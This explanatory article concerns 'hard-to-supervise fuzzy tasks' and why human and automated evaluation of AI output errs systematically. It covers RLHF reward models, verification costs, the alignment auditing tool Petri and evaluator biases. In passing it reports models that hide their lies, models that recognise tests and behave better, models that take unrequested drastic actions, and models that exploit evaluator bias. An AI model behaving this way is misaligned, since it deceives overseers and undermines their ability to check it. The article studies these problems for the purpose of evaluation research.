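# Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks: work without clear criteria that people misjudge systematically

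## What is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task?

A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is a piece of work that has no clear criteria for success and whose results people tend to misjudge in a consistent way. Developers of language models rely on human opinion both to train a model and to check what it produces, so a task on which that opinion is consistently wrong can spoil both steps without anybody noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced the full phrase in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026). They were thinking mainly of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them.

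Suppose a research team trains a small language model to lie about its own actions, then finds a training method that stops the lying. Researchers call the small model a model organism, after the flies and mice used in biology. Someone then has to judge how strong the evidence is, if there is any, that the same method will keep a model a hundred times larger honest. Nobody trained the larger model to lie, and it may or may not be lying.

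No test answers that question. The team can count how often the small model lies, but they don't know whether that result applies to the large model. Applying the method to the large model and then questioning it wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that had learned to hide its lies would give the same reassuring answers as an honest one. Expert opinion is of limited help. One specialist may think lying works much the same way in models of every size, while another may think a fault somebody installed on purpose has little in common with one that developed on its own. Neither can prove the other wrong, and if they agree, it may be only because they took the same assumption from the same papers.

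### Stating the criteria and judging the result

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. Their examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, so it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Their examples include identifying objects in images and working out what a research paper implies.

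Fuzziness is a spectrum, since most real jobs mix work that has clear criteria with work that doesn't. For example, automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, involves running code. But a person or an AI also has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings, and no specification covers those choices.

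"Fuzzy" answers the question of whether anyone can write down in advance what counts as success. Whether people recognise success when they see it is a separate matter, and writers on the subject often run the two together. The AISI authors' example of a bus pulls them apart nicely. Nobody can write out a rule, in terms of coloured dots, that separates all pictures containing a bus from all pictures without one. Almost any adult gets the answer right anyway. So the task is fuzzy and easy to supervise. (The example also shows a loose joint in the definition. Experts do not disagree about buses, so disagreement can't be a requirement for fuzziness. The missing criteria do the real work.)

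Formal proofs are at the opposite end from fuzzy tasks. The mathematician writes every step in an exact notation and a program checks each one against fixed rules, which leaves very little for anyone to judge. But a crisp task can still be hard for people to check. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has just as definite a standard of correctness, yet CeSIA's *Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, warns that checking a complex one is exhausting and prone to mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also list compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models.

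Go is a more extreme case of the same thing. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) observes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Even champions would therefore be poor supervisors of individual moves. Their misjudgements do little harm because the program learns from who wins each game. The same is true of other tasks that have a criterion independent of human judgement.

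Nobody can state the criterion for judging what the small model's cure implies about the large model, and people's sense of the answer is untrustworthy. This makes it a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Under the AISI definition, human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, and the word "systematically" is important. If evaluators (the people who rate, compare or review outputs) erred only at random, a developer could ask more of them and average the errors away, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

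Whether a task is hard to supervise also depends on who supervises it. A comment on Cotra's post describes a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what she wants but doesn't know contract law, so she can't tell a sound clause from a dangerous one that reads well. An owner with legal training could do so with the same contract. AI researchers worry most about tasks that are hard for everyone to supervise.

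### How human judgement trains a model

CeSIA divides supervising a model into feedback, which is the information the model receives so that it can improve, and evaluation, which means checking how well the model did after a task.

The best-known way of turning human opinion into feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a model writing two or more answers to the same request. An evaluator reads them and picks the better one, or gives each a rating. Training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers use the verdicts they have collected to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what evaluators will prefer. It gives every answer *A* a score *r(A)*, and in the usual arrangement the scores translate into a predicted choice like this:

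$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the evaluators' actual choices. The original model then writes new answers, most of which no person reads. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

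The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. The score follows correctness when evaluators prefer correct answers, but if they consistently prefer a polished mistake, the mistake scores higher and the reward model is still working as designed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a remark reproduced by Willison (2024). It measures which responses human raters statistically seem to like, as a proxy for the real objective of solving the problem. Karpathy doubted that anyone could easily do better on open-ended work, since summarising an article has no equivalent of winning a game.

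People also judge finished work directly, as when a manager decides whether to act on a model's report or a researcher decides whether to believe its analysis. These readers often resemble the evaluators whose judgments were used to train the model, so they are liable to miss the same things.

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI class writing as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. They attribute models' skill at writing to training on the reliable signal that people can give for it. They therefore disagree with people who take this skill as a sign that training models on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code, will also improve their performance on fuzzy ones.

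This seems right for much of what people mean by good writing. A reader notices a clumsy sentence immediately, even without being able to name the rule it breaks. Someone who receives comments on a draft can usually tell within minutes whether they help, even though a helpful comment is hard to define. But writing also has to be true and complete. A summary may read beautifully but leave out the one caveat that mattered, and only someone who knows the original will notice. A long factual essay can persuade a reader who has no way to check its claims. CeSIA lists summarising among the tasks for which a training signal is hard to produce, reasoning that success depends partly on the individual reader. The AISI placement holds up well for style and readability but much less well for accuracy. That weakens their rebuttal a little, but it hardly helps the other side, because if evaluators can't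 reliably tell accurate writing from inaccurate writing, the judgement that "models already write well" also needs caution.

### Where the term comes from

In 2021 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used "fuzzy tasks" to mean tasks, such as giving health advice, for which no simple training signal generated by an algorithm or hard-coded by a programmer is adequate. She wanted researchers to practise on models that had the potential to outdo their supervisors at a particular job. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had been trained on a vast amount of writing about illness and seemed capable of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but when asked for advice it tended to imitate a random internet user.

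Cotra's definition concerns the training signal and leaves open whether people judge such tasks well, but the discussion already includes the worry that people misjudge them. She pointed out that if a model can improve on what people can demonstrate "or even reliably recognize", it isn't obvious how to draw out its full ability with human feedback. A commenter thought that by far the most likely failure was a product designed to look good to human supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. She did not agree that plain human feedback would produce the most impressive-looking results, and she hoped that work on such tasks would push researchers to move beyond that method.

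The AISI authors take the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" from "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. Leike had long been interested in extending human feedback to harder work. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) presented ideas for scaling up RLHF as tasks grow more difficult. By January 2026 he was writing of "hard fuzzy tasks". In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) counted automated alignment research among them and admitted that his team had made little progress on such tasks. The team had spent a good part of 2025 on them in its work on scalable oversight, the name for methods that help people supervise work they could not judge reliably unaided. He also mentioned research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, as something researchers don't know how to evaluate reliably.

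A "hard fuzzy" task could be hard to do or hard to judge. The AISI paper of May 2026 removed this ambiguity by using the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for the second meaning and defining it as a task on which human judgement is flawed.

Usage outside these papers is looser. CeSIA stays close to Cotra and calls a task fuzzy when training signals for it are hard to generate. This includes driving through busy city streets, where a programmer will struggle to write the reward because contexts vary and traffic laws sometimes conflict. Yet people rarely misjudge a collision. *Benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post about testing AI systems on software engineering, defines "fuzzy" as "hard to evaluate". Spotting a bus is easy to evaluate, so it is not fuzzy by that definition. These differences matter because a method that works when training signals are hard to generate may not help when evaluators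 are mistaken.

### Can judgement be flawed where there are no criteria?

One objection to this idea is that if nobody can say what makes an answer good, it is unclear what the evaluators are getting wrong.

The objection is wrong for tasks that have a correct answer but no reliable way to find it that anyone can write down. The large model in the opening example either hides its lies or doesn't, whether or not anyone knows how to check. The objection does hold for some other tasks. When two readers prefer different endings to a story, perhaps neither is mistaken. If so, the task isn't hard to supervise in the AISI sense, however fuzzy it is, because that category requires an answer that could differ from what people approve of.

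Often such a difference comes to light later, through outcomes. In a note for his AISI colleagues, Charlie Griffin gives the example of a document on company culture, which nobody can grade with confidence but which may affect something measurable, such as profit. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, makes a similar point about ideas for making AI systems more capable. They are hard to assess in isolation, but their effects eventually show up, or fail to, in benchmark scores. Bowkis and colleagues use an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, and physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They had no agreed checklist for a good theory of light, yet they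 were wrong in the same way.

Replication can expose an error too. If reviewers approve a finding and careful repetitions of the study fail to reproduce it, their approval looks mistaken. According to the AISI paper, this sort of correction works less well in psychology than in physics because psychological hypotheses are harder to verify with high confidence. A third way to expose an error is to consult a better-informed judge, such as the lawyer who reads the owner's contract or the doctor who reads the advice that a patient found convincing.

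When none of these signs is available, evaluators may still contradict themselves. If someone prefers report A to report B in the morning and B to A in the afternoon, with no new information, at least one of those verdicts didn't track quality. Inconsistency is the weakest of the signs because it doesn't reveal which verdict was bad, and checking for it won't catch people who make the same mistake every time.

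Agreement among evaluators has a similar limit. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. On the tasks that are hardest to verify, its designers have to treat human judgement as the truth, so they looked for cases where people agree. The benchmark can show whether a model shares the researchers' taste, but if they are all mistaken about a proposal, a model scores well by making the same mistake.

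Some tasks lack nearly all of these resources. Griffin describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what happens in a body. In many fields, people can move gradually from safe feedback to direct feedback. For example, a developer who wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and eventually let it run a company. Griffin worries that alignment may not allow such gradual steps. Nobody can release a misaligned system far more capable than people, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system.

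The other checks work little better there. Repeating the small-model experiment confirms a result about small models but doesn't strengthen the inference to large ones. A better-informed judge may not exist. Waiting helps with some questions, because much of what is hard to check now will be easier to check later. But experts can disagree for years about whether a research programme was worth pursuing.

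The claim that people misjudge tasks whose results are never checked is extrapolated from tasks whose results were eventually checked. This is a fair reason for worry, but it is far from a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of stand-in task that would let researchers count errors. One is work that an expert can judge and a novice can't, with the expert's verdict treated as the truth. The other is research that people completed after a model's training data ends, so that the answer exists and the model hasn't seen it. Neither would directly measure how often experts err on a question that nobody has yet answered.

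## What makes the result hard to check?

A team that has stopped a small language model from lying, and wants to know whether the same method would work on a far larger one, faces several problems. Specialists disagree about what would count as strong evidence, the true answer may not be known for years, and testing the method directly could be dangerous. Many other tasks have only one of these problems. It helps to separate them because a remedy for one often doesn't help with another. For example, a better-qualified reviewer would still have to wait for an outcome that takes ten years to appear. All of these problems come from the work itself, so even an unbiased reviewer would face them.

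### Checking can cost as much as doing

Much of the hope for supervising AI systems depends on checking work being easier than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this the asymmetry of verification. For example, solving a Sudoku involves trying many candidate numbers, while checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

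For some tasks, checking the work takes about as much effort as doing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Checking can also take longer than doing the work. A writer can put a dozen false claims into an essay in a few minutes, and a fact-checker may need days to find them all.

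People can make a result easier to check by preparing in advance. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of tests lets a programmer check new code without reading it. But someone has to have the answer already or know which tests to write. Nobody has an answer key for open research questions, and the blogger Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

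Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this gap: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Training goes best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. A Sudoku meets all these conditions except perhaps the last. A research agenda (a plan for years of work on a question) meets almost none, because specialists disagree about what makes one good, results take years, and nobody can run a hundred agendas side by side to see which was best. Reviewers could rank them, but their rankings would depend on the same doubtful opinions.

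Wei's evidence is that AI systems have solved most proposed benchmarks, and most of those were easy to verify. This supports the claim that AI systems quickly learn to do tasks that are easy to check. It is little evidence about tasks that are hard to check because, as Wei also remarks, a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular.

A quick check can also miss things the owner cares about, as one of his own examples shows. He writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. But a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether an intruder could read her private messages. The same happens in other trades. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of structural calculations that seem fine until the building collapses in the first storm.

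Work that takes little effort to check can still be misjudged. Leike has claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. He may well be right about the effort, since a reviewer can read in a day a paper that took a year to write. But if reviewers tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, they will approve it whether they spend a day or a month.

### Too much to read

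There can be too much material for a person to review, even when each item is easy to judge. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which one AI system puts another through simulated situations and a third scores the transcripts. A first trial produced 555 transcripts for each of 14 models, or 7,770 in all. Transcripts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at 7,500 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 3,900 hours to read them all, or about two years of full-time work.

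Reading a sample of transcripts helps if faults are common, but if a serious fault appears in one transcript in a thousand, someone who reads a hundred at random has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce research faster than people do, which would pressure reviewers to hurry and make them more likely to miss mistakes.

### Missing knowledge and missing standards

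Other work is short enough to read but too specialised for the reader. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it would be hard, even with AI assistance, to help average workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, evaluate new research in string theory. A string theorist could evaluate that research, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about arguments that no person could follow, because they rest on alien concepts or on patterns an AI system has learned from vast amounts of data.

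Even when somebody understands the argument, the person who must act on it may not. A commenter on Griffin's note compares governments and chief executives with the US Army officers who had to take the physicists' word on whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Perhaps a mathematician could vouch for one part and engineers for another, but the commenter "wouldn't bet the world on it". Somebody would still have to judge whether the parts fit together.

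In other fields, experts have the knowledge but no shared standard of success. Carlsmith finds a reasonable amount of agreement in philosophy about which work is top-quality, but much less about which answers are true. A reviewer in such a field can reward careful argument with some confidence, but may still not know whether its conclusion is right.

### Outcomes that come late, or that nobody can afford to see

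Wei imagines someone recommending a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test for benefits to the general population. A business strategy also eventually makes money or doesn't, but Carlsmith points out that training an AI system on such slow results takes a great deal of time and yields few examples to learn from. The answer to a forecast about the distant future will exist one day, but too late to help the person who has to grade the forecast now, and ethical questions may never get an answer to check against.

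In most of these cases, people can at least wait for the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, April 2026) raises a concern about tasks that are "unsafe to verify", where the informative test is itself dangerous. Making money mostly doesn't have this problem. Griffin describes a progression from a virtual trading wallet to a real one to a whole company, in which the feedback becomes more direct as the risk grows. Virtual trades put no money at risk, but they don't move real prices, so success with them may not carry over to real trades. Real trades can lose the owner's money, and maximising a company's valuation brings larger financial and legal risks. Even then, an irresponsible company could probably try something, see it fail and try again a few times.

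Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, also allows repeated attempts. To settle an argument over a proposed change to how a model learns, a team can train one model with the change and one without, then compare their benchmark scores. This may be slow and expensive, and with a poor benchmark the team will answer the wrong question, but nobody has to risk a disaster to get the result. Griffin claims only that getting this feedback is safe, and adds that the resulting AI system may still be dangerous.

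The direct test of alignment research could be a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on safer substitutes. One obvious substitute is to train models to produce what human evaluators think is good alignment research, but those evaluators' judgments are in doubt. Griffin worries less about infrequent feedback, because he thinks it hampers alignment and capabilities research more evenly.

How bad this is depends on whether lessons from present models carry over to superhuman ones, and Griffin says people disagree about this. One commenter is fairly relaxed about it because AI progress has so far been continuous and the gaps between successive models have been shrinking. Small steps would help a lot if each new model's faults were visible and survivable, but much less if a fault stayed hidden for several steps and then appeared in a model that nobody could safely switch off.

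### Who or what does the checking

Carlsmith sorts research by the means available for evaluating it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a measurement does the checking. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which scores how well a model predicts text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it always gives that word a probability of one in a hundred. If the loss falls on text the model hasn't seen before, the model has become better at predicting such text, and people have little room to dispute that.

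"Normal science" covers physics, biology and most other experimental work. Scientists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, and they can't measure either with a single number. They do much of the checking with experiments and formal methods such as mathematics, which rule out ideas that people would otherwise go on defending. Carlsmith's evidence is that fields seem to struggle where these aids are weak. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and debates in theoretical physics drag on when no prediction can be tested.

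Conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, is also hard to check because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. The label depends on how people evaluate the work, not on how imaginative it is. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Questions can leave this category if they become testable, as some have about deceptive AI systems, which researchers once discussed almost entirely in theory.

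Alignment research contains all three. Much of it is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating that part, because researchers can run tests on a model at computer speed and examine its internals. He worries more about overall strategies and arguments about untested dangers, which are mostly conceptual. He does not claim to know that these will be harder to automate. In 2025 he already found AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual arguments don't have to wait for lab experiments.

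A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that Carlsmith underrates how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. The objection has merit, since experiments can only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of, and a measurement is limited by the idea behind it. But the classification still holds, because a biologist with a confused concept has a decent chance of running into data that don't fit, while a futurist usually has to wait for such data.

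Researchers can also turn some alignment work into a matter of making a number go up. In a 2026 study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, deception among them, and scored each method by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{perfect}}-s_{\text{before}}}$$

A method that raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The best method also stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. But the fraction of the gap closed is calculated from scores on a test that somebody designed, so it is meaningful only to the extent that the test measures honesty well.

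A critic of *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science* rejects its goal of measuring progress, arguing that great science produces new ways of seeing a subject, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. This seems too strong as an argument against measurement, but the critic is right that measurements leave out this kind of progress.

### The judgement calls in an automated test

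Automated alignment tests involve judgement calls at every stage, even though software runs the scenarios and produces numerical results. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls this kind of auditing the best measure of alignment available, though a "very imperfect" one. Anthropic has used one such tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Someone first has to decide what to look for. Petri's original release had 111 starting scenarios and 36 scoring categories, including deceiving the user and self-preservation. Anthropic describes them as examples for other researchers to change, which is sensible, because no theory establishes that these 36 categories are the right ones. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), another set of behavioural tests, attaches explicit pass and fail criteria to each scenario. This makes the scoring more definite, but someone still has to decide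 what counts as good behaviour.

Small choices in building the setting can also change what the test measures. Anthropic tested whether a model that found evidence of wrongdoing would decide on its own to report it, but the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know. A model that then reported the wrongdoing might only have been acting on the auditor's suggestion, so the test now measured whether it followed instructions.

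Models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made its test scenarios more realistic. Among other changes, it moved tempting opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material. Together, the changes cut Claude models' rate of visible test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that this was likely because some models had missed the opportunity, though the scores alone could have suggested that those models had chosen not to act.

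Someone then has to interpret the transcripts. In the original Petri experiments, some models tried to report an organisation for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Readers might disagree over whether this shows a worrying readiness to act on poor evidence or harmless confusion caused by an odd scenario. Anthropic says that "misaligned behavior" is subjective and expects reasonable people to disagree about it.

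AI judges now do most of this reading, and they have quirks of their own. *AM-Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for harmful conduct by AI agents, compared its judge with a human expert on 105 responses. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.79 on whether the behaviour was misaligned and 0.68 on the model's reasoning. Both figures are respectable, but the judge often read neutral phrases as malicious because of how the scenario had framed them. Agreement with one expert also doesn't show that the expert was right.

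Finally, the result depends on someone's decisions about what to report. Suppose a model deceives the user in a tenth of the scenarios that give it a chance to. Its overall deception rate is 5% if half the scenarios offer that chance and 2% if a fifth do, even though the model is the same. Anthropic calls this mix of scenarios "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models with each other instead of relying on the absolute scores. That is reasonable when every model faces the same scenarios, but a test can still affect models differently. In the 2025 trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with GPT-5 for the strongest safety profile, but Anthropic thought Sonnet's tendency to recognise tests had made some of its scores for bad behaviour slightly too low. Whoever reports the result must also decide whether to put that caveat in the headline or further down, which affects what a busy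 reader concludes about the model's safety.

### Five tasks compared

The scores below are rough judgements of how much each property obstructs checking, from 0 (hardly at all) to 2 (severely). Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a company can overcome the expense of a check by spending more money, but that won't help if the check is too dangerous to run.

| Task | No agreed criterion | Outcome late or absent | Outcome too dangerous to observe | Evaluator lacks knowledge | Too much to read | Checking costs as much as doing |
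|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solving a Sudoku | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommending a new diet for the general population | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Proposing a way to make a model more capable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Testing a current model's behaviour automatically | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Setting a research agenda for aligning superhuman AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

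## Why do evaluators err in the same direction?

People can misjudge work even when it is cheap, quick and safe to check, and asking more of them cures only some of their mistakes. Suppose *n* evaluators score the same research report. Everyone's score misses the report's true quality by the same bias *b*, and each person adds a random error, or noise, with a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. If the random errors are independent, the average score has an expected squared error of

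$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

If evaluators share a bias of *b* = 0.5 and their independent errors have a standard deviation of *s* = 1, one evaluator has an expected squared error of 1.25. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators reduces it to 0.5, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.26. Adding more evaluators can't reduce it below 0.25, the square of the shared bias.

The first few extra evaluators reduce error a lot, but later ones help much less. With a hundred evaluators, bias accounts for 96% of the remaining error, and adding more people with the same bias would not remove it. A different hundred people would probably arrive at nearly the same average score, so a developer could mistake that stability for accuracy and be confident in a wrong answer.

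When evaluators choose between two answers instead of scoring them, adding evaluators can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If each evaluator independently has a 60% chance of preferring the worse answer, a majority of 101 evaluators will prefer it about 98% of the time.

Real errors are rarely this simple. The biases of a strict reviewer and a lenient one partly cancel. When reviewers have all read the same misleading abstract, their mistakes don't cancel within a panel, even though they may look random from one report to the next. If *s* = 1 and the random errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.2, an extra 0.2 of squared error remains no matter how large the panel is. How much a larger panel helps therefore depends partly on why reviewers make the same mistakes.

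### When experience helps

Experienced evaluators are less biased in some fields, but psychologists have disagreed about which ones. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed, and concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

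Chess players work under fixed rules and get quick feedback, since a bad move often loses a piece within minutes. Researchers have estimated that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which takes about a decade of serious play.

Clinicians get informative signs and prompt feedback for only some parts of their job. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Infants who are falling ill show early signs, and a nurse who has seen many of them finds out fairly soon which ones were ill. A psychotherapist predicting how a patient will be doing in ten years gets little feedback, and it arrives late. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm among professionals. It is hard to guard against because neither the professionals nor the people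 observing them can easily tell where the skill ends.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them. This must have made his predictions look very accurate.

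A research reviewer, like a clinician, has the two conditions for some judgements but not others. If she says an analysis used the wrong statistical test, someone can rerun it and show her whether she was right. But she may also have to judge whether a method that stopped a small model from lying will work on a much larger one, and nobody yet knows which features of small experiments predict how large models behave. If she recommends a paper on such a method, she may never hear whether its conclusion held up. She may even be in something like the physician's position, since work that reviewers approve tends to attract money and followers, and its popularity can then be mistaken for evidence that it was right.

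An evaluator may feel just as confident when she is wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together rather than how good the information is.

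### Political experts and clinical psychologists

Philip Tetlock tested experts in a field where both conditions are poor. For a study published in 2005, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living to assign probabilities to future events, such as whether some measure would rise, fall or stay about the same, and then waited to see what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, these highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

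Kahneman and Klein blame the environment more than the experts for the failed forecasts. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have said how. On this view, no amount of expertise would have made the forecasts accurate, though a wiser expert might have given them with less confidence.

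In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or whether a patient would relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, Grove and colleagues made the same comparison across 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65.

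Bias explains only part of these results. Meehl found that clinicians routinely neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in general, when they discussed a particular patient. But much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in a 1970 study. He had 29 clinicians use personality test scores to judge which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic, and then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighted the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since a model had no information that its clinician lacked, its advantage came from always giving the same verdict on the same scores.

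A reward model resembles Goldberg's models, so it should remove some of the noise in evaluators' judgments. But it keeps any bias that runs through all of those judgments, and a model in training can learn to exploit that bias.

### Why the same wrong answer comes to mind

Most people go wrong in the same way partly because those who lack the skill to answer well usually still have an answer, and the same one occurs to most of them. A lack of skill alone explains why a judgement is poor, but not why the errors are similar.

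The psychologist Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents first. The right answer is 5 cents, and it takes a few seconds to check that 10 cents is wrong. Kahneman and Klein report that about 50% of students at top American universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones gave the intuitive wrong answer. In the second group, a majority vote would pick the wrong answer by a wide margin. The task had a clear criterion for correctness, but that didn't help students who didn't check their answers against it.

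Other errors come from answering an easier question than the one asked, which Kahneman and Frederick called attribute substitution. When people are told that Julie, a graduating student, could read fluently at age four, they guess that her university grades are about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess would be much closer to average. Similarly, an evaluator who finds it hard to tell whether a report's conclusion is true may judge how well the report reads instead.

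How easy a text is to read seems to influence whether people believe it. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short factual statements, such as that Osorno is in Chile, in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. Length may have a similar effect. Longer answers often contain more information, so favouring them makes some sense. But Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is both flimsy and redundant makes people too confident, and a long report can easily repeat one weak result in several forms.

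Evaluators also let one impressive quality influence how they judge the rest, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, note that baseball scouts gave too much weight to how a player looked, even though they had plenty of opportunity to learn what makes a good player. Evaluators might likewise overrate a report because it has handsome charts and tidy code.

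Evaluators can also err in the same direction because they all saw the same number first, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask another group the same about $30,000, and then have everyone estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the starting figures. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMW, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagen. People confidently deny that the first number affected them. If every reviewer reads the author's own estimate of a risk before forming one, anchoring would pull all their estimates towards the author's.

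Evaluators who know how a decision turned out can misjudge the decision itself. In a 1988 study of this outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to people, many of them medical, and gave them the same facts and odds that the decision-maker had. Only the outcome varied. People rated the decision and the thinking behind it more favourably when the outcome was good, even though a doctor who accepts a reasonable risk has made the same choice whether the patient lives or dies. Similarly, people may think too highly of someone who designed a careless safety test if the tested model later behaves well.

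People also prefer conclusions they already hold, but this bias pushes people with different views in different directions. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it read about two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. Each side thought the study that supported its own view was better conducted. A panel with equal numbers from both sides would have cancelled much of this bias, but a panel made up only of supporters would have erred in the same direction.

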